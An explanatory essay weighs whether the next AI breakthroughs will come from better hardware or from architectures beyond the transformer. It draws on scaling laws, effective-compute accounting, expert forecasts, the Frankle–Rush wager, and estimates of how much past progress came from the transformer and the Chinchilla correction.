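# Will future AI breakthroughs come from more efficient hardware or from architectures beyond the transformer?

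## What counts as a hardware gain, and what counts as a new architecture?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models run ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most of what people now call AI. They have improved quickly because companies have bought far more computer chips, the chips have become better value, and researchers have learned to get more from each calculation through new designs, new training methods and better data. Forecasters disagree about whether the next large advance will come from hardware, from data and training, or from a successor to the transformer, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. The transformer is now so common that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, October 2026) uses "LLM" in its broad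 sense to mean a "large transformer-based model".

Part of the disagreement is about words. "Hardware", "compute" and "architecture" can each mean several things, so people who agree on every fact can still give opposite answers.

### How a transformer works

A transformer is a neural network, made of layers of multiplications and additions. Training sets the adjustable numbers in these layers, called parameters. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the basic 2017 model). It then adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which does two jobs.

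The first job is attention, which moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with every token's key, which gives one score per pair, high where the two match. It scales the scores, converts them into weights that add up to one (a function called softmax does this), and sums the values in those proportions. In symbols, with Q, K and V for all the queries, keys and values and d for the length of a key:

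output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", the vector for "it" can take in a large share of the value for "trophy". A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, using two rounds of multiplication with a simple non-linear step between them.

After the last layer, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the model makes these predictions on existing text, with a mask that hides the later tokens, and the training algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next. The size of the error is called the loss. The algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

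Every query is compared with every key, so a text of n tokens takes about n² comparisons, or a million for 1,000 tokens and a hundred million for 10,000. (The mask removes about half of them, but the number still grows with n².) Vaswani and colleagues put the computation in an attention layer at n²·d, where d now stands for the width of the vectors, and in a recurrent layer at n·d². Recurrent networks are an older design that reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary. Attention therefore needed less computation when the text had fewer tokens than the vectors' width, which was true of most translation work in 2017. It also handles all positions at once, while a recurrent network needs n steps in sequence. This suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications in parallel. On the long documents that models now process, attention needs more computation than a recurrent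 network.

Generating text also takes memory. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the model adds new ones, so software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) treats managing this cache as central to a model's memory needs. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to produce the next one. A hypothetical model might have 80 layers and store 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values per token in each layer, at two bytes per number. Each token would then add about a third of a megabyte, and a text of 100,000 tokens would take up about 33 gigabytes.

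### Training compute and the scaling law

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to counting these operations, gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

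The formula leaves out the n² part of attention, which is small when the text is much shorter than twelve times the width of the vectors, or about 98,000 tokens for a width of 8,192. So a substitute for attention that needs less compute saves little when a model trains on short texts. The savings come from long texts and a smaller KV cache.

More training compute lowers the loss in a regular way. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute. Later studies added a constant to get a better fit, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts, and in plainer letters the law became:

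loss = a + b·C^(−k)

Here a is a floor that no amount of compute removes. It is usually interpreted as the entropy of natural text, since what people write is partly unpredictable. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* interprets it this way too. b sets the height of the curve and k its steepness. If k were 0.05, a value made up for illustration, ten times the compute would cut the loss above the floor by 11%, and halving that loss would take about a million times the compute. Small improvements in k therefore matter a lot.

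The scaling law describes a given training recipe, and a better recipe gets more from the same compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) predicted that the compute used to train Gopher, an earlier model, would have produced a better model if it had been spent on a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla, the model trained to test this, beat Gopher. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that the new split between model size and data, which needed no new chip or architecture, cut the compute required for the same performance by a factor of two to four at the largest scales of the time.

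### Three things inside the word "compute"

People use "more compute" to describe three different changes, only one of which is an improvement in hardware. If a lab buys twice as many chips, it has raised its spending. If a new chip does twice the work for the same price, hardware efficiency has doubled. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, the gain is in software.

Effective compute puts them on one scale. An essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software, where software takes in both algorithms and data. Since training compute is money times what the money buys,

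effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

Suppose, with invented round figures, that in one year spending triples, FLOP per dollar rises 1.4 times and software efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6 times. Factors that multiply add up on a logarithmic scale, so the share of spending is log 3 / log 12.6, or 43%. Hardware efficiency gets 13% and software 43%. (The invented 1.4 is not far from life: Epoch AI finds that AI chips gain about 49% in performance per dollar each year.)

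Whether hardware or software contributed more depends on what counts as hardware. If every purchased chip counts, hardware's share is the sum of the first two shares, or 57%. If only better chips count, it is 13%, less than a third of the software share.

The factors are also harder to separate in practice than in the formula. A chip's advertised speed is its maximum. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP on 10,000 chips over 14.8 days, about a fifth of what those chips could have done at their peak rate, according to figures in the forum post *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*. Software can recover some of that loss. FlashAttention, a program that computes ordinary attention while moving less data within the chip, ran two to four times faster than strong alternatives, according to Fichtl and colleagues. It changes neither the chip nor the architecture, but it appears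 in the formula as more FLOP per dollar. FLOP are also hard to compare across chips, because chips differ in what counts as one operation and in how many digits they carry, as *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out.

The factors also affect one another. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better algorithms make compute more worth buying. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C): if the old method needs C to reach some result, the new one needs C/f(C). If a method only lowers b in the scaling law, f is constant, but if it raises k and leaves the floor unchanged, f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − k_old/k_new). If k rose from 0.04 to 0.05 (invented values), f(C) would grow in proportion to C^0.2,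 so the gain would become ten times larger when compute grew 100,000 times. Both the researchers who found the method and whoever paid for the chips would deserve credit for that gain. A formula with three separate factors can't divide that credit, and the invented 43% for software would be partly a result of spending.

Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger model, distorts the compute count in a different way. The student seems to need very little compute for what it can do, because the usual count omits the compute that went into its teacher. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a lab match existing abilities with less compute but does not take it beyond them.

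### A ladder of architectural change

"New architecture" needs the same treatment. Changes to the transformer run from small to drastic, and it helps to set them out in order.

| Change | What it leaves in place | Example | Still a transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tweak inside the transformer | Full attention throughout | Attention heads that share keys and values; mixture of experts | Yes |
| A hybrid model | Full attention in some layers | MiniMax-01; Olmo Hybrid | Depends who is asked |
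| A replacement for attention everywhere | Next-token training | Mamba; RWKV | Usually no |
| A new objective or learning algorithm | Sometimes the entire network | Text diffusion | Often yes |

A mixture of experts splits the feed-forward network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Hybrids such as Olmo Hybrid, from the research institute Ai2, combine attention with recurrent layers. Mamba and RWKV replace full attention with a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens. Diffusion models start from scrambled or blanked-out text and restore it over several rounds.

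The bottom row does not fit the order perfectly. A lab can change what a network learns from, or how it learns, without changing any layer of the transformer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came from adding a new stage of training to the old architecture. Diffusion models are also hard to classify. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, has a bet with Jonathan Frankle that transformers will lose their lead by January 1, 2027. In the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (2022), Rush was asked whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would win him the bet. He was not sure and said he would have to ask Frankle.

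The bet, as reproduced in Manifold's prediction market *Is attention all you need?*, is that "a Transformer-like model" will still be the best at most language benchmarks. Traders soon asked whether hybrids and mixtures of experts qualified. One of them asked Rush and reported that mixtures of experts count as long as each expert is a transformer. The rules of a second market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, are meant to be exact. A model qualifies if attention layers do most of the mixing between tokens, and linear attention, an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to n, counts as attention.

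Whether MiniMax-01 counts as a transformer depends on that clause. It uses full attention in one layer out of eight and linear attention in the other seven, so it is a transformer under the market's rule but would not be under a rule that required full attention in most layers. Even the market's rule does not cleanly separate transformers from other architectures, since Fichtl and colleagues describe RWKV as linear attention turned into a recurrent network, and Mamba-2 as a union of its own method with attention.

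### What would count as a breakthrough

Most of the improvements that arrive each month keep AI on its existing trend. A breakthrough should be something that trend did not predict. It could be a single change that reaches a result with far less compute than the old scaling law requires, or an ability that the old recipe did not produce at any scale. Ten times less compute is a reasonable threshold, because a smaller saving would be hard to distinguish from a single year's growth in the invented example above.

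The 2017 transformer passes this test. On English-to-German translation, the basic model scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, scored 26.4 with 23 times as much training compute. Chinchilla's two- to fourfold gain was important but does not pass.

An apparent jump may only mean that the trend line was wrong, though, especially if the line was fitted to much smaller models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Chinchilla's formula to small training runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

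New abilities are easy to notice, but effective compute cannot usefully measure them, because it compares ways of doing the same thing. GPT-3 handled only text, so no amount of extra compute would have taught it to read images. By this measure, a model that can read images would be infinitely more efficient, a result that the post *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* calls silly.

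Even the transformer, the clearest case of an architectural breakthrough, owed a good deal to hardware. Vaswani and colleagues chose between two standard forms of attention with similar theoretical complexity. They explained that theirs was much faster in practice because it could use highly optimised code for matrix multiplication, the operation GPUs do best. Rush said on the CS224U podcast that it would be "a real coincidence" if the architecture that runs fastest were also the smartest. On that view, the 2017 breakthrough was a design that let researchers use chips they already had.

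Whether the next breakthrough counts as a new architecture may depend on how hybrids, which keep some attention, are classified. If a hybrid counts as an architecture beyond the transformer, such architectures already exist, and the open question is how much they add. If a new architecture must drop attention completely, even a hybrid that beat every other model would count as another win for the transformer. Treating hybrids as a separate category at least avoids settling the question by definition.

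## Who expects the next breakthrough from where, and why?

Some forecasters expect the next breakthrough to come from more computation. Others think AI needs a new paradigm, meaning a new design for the whole system, including its architecture, training objective, learning algorithm and data. A third group expects the transformer to stay and the gains to come from better data, training and tools around it. These positions overlap more than they appear to in debate, and some people hold two at once.

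### More computation

The classic statement of the first view comes from Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward. The argument has four steps:

1. The price of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available within little more than the length of a research project.
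2. Researchers work as if the supply were fixed. They therefore build in what people know about the problem, which helps at first.
3. The built-in knowledge later gets in the way, and progress levels off.
4. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that puts the extra computation into search (trying out many possibilities) or learning.

The best-known example is chess, where in 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. A similar thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

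In all of these cases, general methods beat hand-coded human knowledge. They are less help in choosing between the transformer and a successor, since both would be general methods that learn. In Sutton's example from computer vision, architecture also contributed. Modern vision networks dropped the old hand-made features but kept convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. Researchers had to invent convolution before more computation could make it powerful.

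Sutton's first premise is also narrower than "buy more chips". It concerns hardware efficiency and not spending, which can't grow tenfold for long.

Still, scaling has not stopped working. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published by the news site Transformer in July 2026, found little hard evidence that it would stop soon. According to the article, most leading researchers expect more data and compute to keep improving models in the near term. They disagree about whether this will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

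### A new paradigm

Ilya Sutskever helped start the rush to scale by co-creating the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet and co-founding OpenAI. He now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he said that AI had gone through an age of research (2012 to 2020) and an age of scaling (2020 to 2025), and was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

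Sutskever's reasoning starts with pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Pre-training was a low-risk investment for companies because more data and compute reliably produced a better model. But data is finite, and while Sutskever expects a hundred times more scale to make a difference, he doubts it would transform everything. He thinks the more fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career.

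Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning than models do, and that machines could have it too. He grants that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement. But it had no time to prepare them for algebra or programming, and people still learn both from far fewer examples than a model needs.

The argument depends mostly on that last step, which is open to doubt. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that people may be better only at learning the things that matter in the human world. Mathematics and programming languages are human inventions, so they may suit human minds better than Sutskever allows. Sutskever himself mentions another possible obstacle, that neurons may do more computation than people think.

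He would not tell Patel what the better method is. It need not be a new architecture, since a new learning principle might work on a transformer.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that larger language models alone would not reach human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), a statement from AMI Labs, the company he has since founded, explains why. Predicting what comes next has worked very well for language, but camera images and other sensor data are continuous and noisy, and much of their content is unpredictable, so a model that tries to predict every detail does badly. AMI therefore wants models that predict an abstract summary of the scene and ignore the rest. This is mainly a change of training objective, and a transformer can be trained that way too.

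Jerry Tworek has made the clearest bet on architecture. He left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years because, he said, fundamental research was no longer possible there. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, his new company aims to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers. It also plans to automate its own research, so that small teams with AI agents can do work that used to take whole organisations.

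"Scales better" is a stronger aim than "works better" because it requires a larger k in the scaling law, so that the design's advantage grows with compute. Such a design could perform worse than the transformer in small tests but better in large ones. Core Automation is looking for a new architecture for much the same reason that Sutton trusts computation. It wants a method that makes better use of whatever compute becomes available.

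Other founders depart further from current practice. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and studied under Sutton, started Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience without imitating human data. This fits the end of Sutton's essay, where he asks for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on the internet looks much like an agent that contains what people have already discovered.

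Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs wants to combine language models with symbolic reasoning, because he doubts that a language model alone can invent anything truly new. One of his company's early demonstrations was a strong, light, flexible 3D-printed sheet modelled on a butterfly wing. When two journalists at the publication Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that looked passable to their admittedly untrained eyes. Even so, the sheet is poor evidence that language models can't invent such things alone.

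Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper and is now chief technology officer at Sakana AI, has said he is sick of transformers. That is a reason to work on other architectures, but it isn't evidence that they will outperform transformers.

Investors have put billions of dollars behind these ideas. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion and Silver's over $1 billion. LeCun's raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its investors include Nvidia, which sells the chips that scaling depends on. In August, Axios (2026) reported that Core Automation was seeking up to $500 million. Investors evidently think a new paradigm is worth a gamble, but they could still think it will probably fail. Founders on both sides also need the money, which is a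 reason to discount their confidence somewhat.

### A better architecture may exist without being necessary

In early 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that there is another architecture to find that would be as big a gain over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a recurrent design from 1997, were the standard choice for language before the transformer. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, took the remark as a retreat from Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

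Asked which undervalued area of research might suddenly take off, Altman bet that a better architecture exists, but he did not say that AGI needs one. He also thought that models had finally become smart enough to help find it, so in his view scaling is the route to the new architecture. Marblestone similarly says that a scaled-up model that can't learn continually might invent a way to do so "because it's a researcher", but he doubts this will happen soon.

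Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still needed at roughly 50%. OpenAI may have the most to gain from scaling, but it is also funding work on alternatives. It has hired Noam Shazeer, another co-author of the transformer paper, to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer.

### The transformer stays

Jesus Rodriguez (2026), in *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning*, disputes Sutskever's history. He argues that a return to research into new designs should be producing products with new designs, but the release notes for almost any leading model in 2026 still describe a transformer, often with a mixture of experts. The advertised improvements are in data, reinforcement learning, memory, tool use and answer checking. Rodriguez compares this to Formula 1, where cars keep their four wheels and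 engine while teams find enormous gains in aerodynamics, tyres and pit strategy.

Recent progress is good evidence for this view. Much of the improvement in reasoning, coding and computer use came from reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a new kind of layer in the network. The model tries a task such as writing a program or a proof, software checks the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

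Sutskever replies that this kind of training may make models look more capable than they are. Companies employ teams to invent new practice tasks, and he suspects these teams often draw inspiration from the tests their companies will later report results on. Scores then rise faster than the models' usefulness. He gives the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

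Rodriguez's evidence is also limited, because release notes show where companies found gains after years of adapting their chips, software and staff to the transformer. They can't show how much a rival design would have gained from the same effort.

This third position also depends on computation. Each practice attempt can run to thousands of steps and teaches the model relatively little, so reinforcement learning uses a great deal of compute. Sutskever has heard that companies now spend more on reinforcement learning than on pre-training. He admits it is "a little bit ambiguous" whether to call that scaling or a better method.

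### How long would a new paradigm take?

In May 2026, Scott Alexander disputed the common conclusion that AGI must be far away if Sutskever and LeCun are right that scaling alone will not produce it. His Astral Codex Ten essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists landmarks leading to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024.

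To estimate the wait for the next one he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years should last about T more. The version that fits his figures is

chance of waiting more than t years = T / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. Alexander points out that this is about as long as people who believe in language models expect AGI to take.

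The result depends heavily on which landmark the missing idea resembles. The table repeats his calculation for two more entries on his list and adds the slow end of the range.

| An advance as large as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
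| Modern deep learning | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The same rule that gives a 25% chance of a new transformer by 2029 also gives a 25% chance that it will arrive after 2053. Alexander thinks the rule predicts too late a date, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI will soon add to it. He may well be right, but the rule does not support his argument.

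The list is also very uneven, with a gap of 43 years after 1967 followed by gaps of seven, five and two. Some of that acceleration is probably real, but the selection also contributes, because recent events look larger and old ones drop out. The LSTM, which Altman compared with the transformer, dates from the 43-year gap but is not on the list.

The list mixes architectures with training methods. The entries for 2022 and 2024 are new ways to train and use a transformer, and deep learning in 2010 owed as much to data and chips as to any new architecture. If only architectures count, the latest landmark is nine years old and came 50 years after the previous one. The recent pace of one landmark every few years depends on counting training methods, so it supports Rodriguez more than it supports anyone expecting a new architecture.

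Another gap in the argument is that Lindy's Law estimates only when an advance of a certain size will arrive, not whether it will provide what is still missing for AGI. The next advance as large as the transformer might solve some other problem.

Alexander makes a stronger point about what happens after a discovery. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and companies spent most of that time scaling up. The large computers now exist, so a new paradigm could get huge amounts of compute almost at once. He also expects labs to ignore new paradigms while scaling works and, if it stalls, to spend a few months trying existing proposals until one succeeds. The first prediction looks wrong, given that OpenAI hired Shazeer while scaling was still working. The second assumes that one of the existing proposals is good enough.

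### The Frankle–Rush wager

Frankle wins his bet with Rush if "a Transformer-like model" still leads on most language benchmarks when 2027 begins. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, Frankle's chance of winning was 56% in August 2025. By April 2026, 129 traders put it at 64%. One trader gave up a bet against the transformer after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on improving reinforcement learning instead.

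Forecasters on another site, Metaculus, were far more confident. In May 2024, will_aldred and elifland opened a version of the question there. The forecast rose from 72% among 13 forecasters that October to 90% among 16 in February 2025 and 98% among 19 by November 2025.

These groups are small, so 98% from 19 people is not much better evidence than 90% from 16. The gap between the two sites is still odd. The Metaculus question is about "transformer models", while the wager is about the broader category of "Transformer-like" ones, so the wager should be easier for Frankle to win. Thin trading may explain part of the gap, and doubt about how the two men will rule on a disputed case may explain more.

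A dispute is most likely over a hybrid model. Suppose the best model on January 1 is built like MiniMax-01, with full attention in only one of every eight layers. Frankle could argue that it is like a transformer because it still has attention, feed-forward layers and next-token training. Rush could answer that it mostly uses something other than full attention to move information between tokens. The wording allows both readings. Companies also keep many details of their best models secret, so the judges might not know how many attention layers the winning model has.

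The wager covers only language, so LeCun's ideas about cameras and robots could succeed without affecting it. It also covers a single day, so a trader can consistently bet on the transformer for 2027 and against it for AGI. Traders in Manifold's separate market gave a 44% chance that the first AGI will be a transformer, even though the rules count linear attention as one.

### What expert surveys can settle

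The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In results published in March 2025, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. Fortune took this as support for LeCun. Teun van der Weij noted in a forum post that 67% of the survey's 475 respondents worked in academia and 19% in companies. But AAAI (2025) let people choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body. The 76% may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people, and from those most interested in the subject.

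The question also doesn't distinguish LeCun's position from Rodriguez's, because someone who expects AGI from transformers with better training and memory could also say that scaling current approaches is not enough. The respondents answered before seeing any of the models from the past year and a half.

In a newer survey, run between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their field at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong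 record of accurate predictions, said 2047.

Those dates may be too late. The same experts' median prediction was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The dates also don't show where the experts think progress will come from. An expert who answered 2050 could be expecting cheaper chips, a successor to the transformer, or 24 more years of better training.

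## How much of past progress came from hardware, architecture and data?

People can cite the past decade to argue that the next advance will come from more compute, from a new paradigm, or from better data and training. In the best-known attempt to separate these contributions, Ho and colleagues collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on standard samples of text such as Wikipedia articles. They estimated how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

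They started from a form of the scaling law with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Ho and colleagues then modeled better methods as extra resources. Each passing year multiplies N and D by fixed factors, so a 2020 network performs like a slightly larger 2019 network trained on slightly more text. The best-fitting factors imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, so the yearly reduction could be as small as 1.5-fold or as large as 64-fold.

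By their extrapolation, better methods improved models between 2014 and 2023 as much as using 22,000 times more compute would have. The compute labs used grew about a million-fold over the same period. Together, these amount to a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute, and on a logarithmic scale 58% of that rise comes from the growth in compute itself. In a separate calculation comparing particular pairs of models, compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the reduction in loss and algorithms for 5% to 40%.

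Better chips account for a small part of that growth in compute. Computation per dollar has risen by 30% to 49% a year, depending on which Epoch AI estimate is used, so a dollar buys 11 to 36 times as much computation after nine years. The rest of the millionfold growth came from bigger budgets and longer training runs. On the same logarithmic scale, better chips contributed 10% to 15% of the rise in effective compute, better methods 42%, and spending and longer runs 43% to 48%.

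### Searching for a gain of 22,000×

Nobody had observed a gain of that size. Ho and colleagues themselves noted that no comparison in their data reached even 10,000×. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the gain by experiment.

In a test called an ablation, researchers took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one improvement at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Replacing the modern activation function (the non-linear step in the feed-forward network) raised the compute needed by 17%, and replacing the modern way of marking a token's position raised it by 44%. Three schedules for changing the size of the training steps differed by less than 5%. The largest gains were just under 2×. One came from moving normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer within a steady range,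 to an earlier point in the layer, and another came from using the AdamW training algorithm instead of simpler gradient descent.

Multiplying such figures together exaggerates the total. When the group undid four improvements at once, efficiency fell only 1.3-fold, although multiplying their separate effects gave a 3.4-fold loss. The group compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

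The tested changes, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, together accounted for a gain of less than 10×. Published estimates for untested changes, such as about 2× for mixtures of experts, added less than another 10×, leaving more than 200× unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Most of the missing gain appeared when the group repeated the comparison at different sizes. They trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters on the same web pages and compared the best loss each design could reach with a given amount of compute. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

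The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its benefit grows with training compute. In the latest version of the paper, its k in the scaling law is 0.093, compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer with 2017-style components had a k of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed it.

The two measured gains are enough for a rough extrapolation. Compute rises 30-fold between them and the gain rises 4.1-fold. If the gain grows as a power of the transformer's compute, the exponent is

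log(26 / 6.3) / log(30) ≈ 0.42

Compute rises by another factor of 3.3 million between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 10²³ FLOP. This multiplies the gain by about 530, from 26× to roughly 14,000×. Epoch AI extends the published curves to the same point and gets over 20,000×, which is the same order of magnitude. The revised values of k give a slightly smaller gain. When the gain is measured against the new method's compute, the exponent is k_new/k_old − 1, or 0.39 here, and the gain at 10²³ FLOP is about 8,000×.

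All of these figures extrapolate a long way. The group trained no LSTM with more than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so an estimate for 10²³ assumes that the same pattern holds while compute grows another million times. Small errors in k also change the estimates a lot. The revised paper estimates a total gain of 3,360× by 2023. If the difference between the two values of k were a quarter smaller, the gain would be 485×, and if it were a quarter larger, the gain would be 35,860×. The estimates vary this much even when the curves are held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the group has measurements.

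The result also depends on what was tested. The networks read only 128 tokens at a time, and transformers probably have a larger advantage on long texts. But the LSTM was a pre-transformer design, and a modern recurrent network might have done better.

An older comparison also supports a growing advantage for the transformer, at least up to 2017 levels of compute. Ho and colleagues recount that Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. That is well above the 26× in the small experiments and not far from the 91× that Gundlach and colleagues' curves give for the compute of 2017. The comparison can't show that the advantage kept growing for the next several orders of magnitude, and nobody is likely to train an LSTM with 10²³ FLOP to test that.

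The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake in the advice on dividing extra compute between network size and training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al.) had advised labs to spend most of it on larger networks, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training text as C^0.27, where C is compute. Chinchilla's designers found that the two should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two recipes perform almost equally well near 10²⁰ FLOP, but that the older one needs nearly ten times the compute at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

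These two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, account for almost all the progress the group could reconstruct. In the paper's original version, from November 2025, the total gain reaches 6,930× by 2023, and the two changes make up 89% of it on a logarithmic scale. In the revised version, the total is 3,360× and their share is 88%. Both totals still leave a three- to sevenfold efficiency gain unexplained, which the group thinks could come from data, better tokenizers or many small changes.

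### Progress relative to what?

If a method's advantage depends on compute, the rate of algorithmic progress has no single value. Suppose a company keeps the same transformer design and only increases the compute each year. Its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

This probably explains an odd result in the 2024 study. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a gain of only 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×), about a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. In their main model, they used the same exponents for every architecture, so an advantage that grew with compute would have looked like steady yearly progress by the whole field. They also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted almost as well. Published results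 alone were not enough to distinguish the two explanations, so the later experiments are valuable despite their small size.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates how much of the gain needed larger computers. With compute growing as it did historically, the reconstructed gain by 2025 is 21,400×. For a lab that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155×, and nearly all of that still comes from the transformer. The difference matters for whether automated researchers could make rapid progress without more compute.

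### After the transformer

Architectures introduced after 2017 account for relatively little of the reconstructed gain. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He estimates 2–3× for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2× for techniques they left out. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and his figures rely heavily on those of Gundlach and colleagues.

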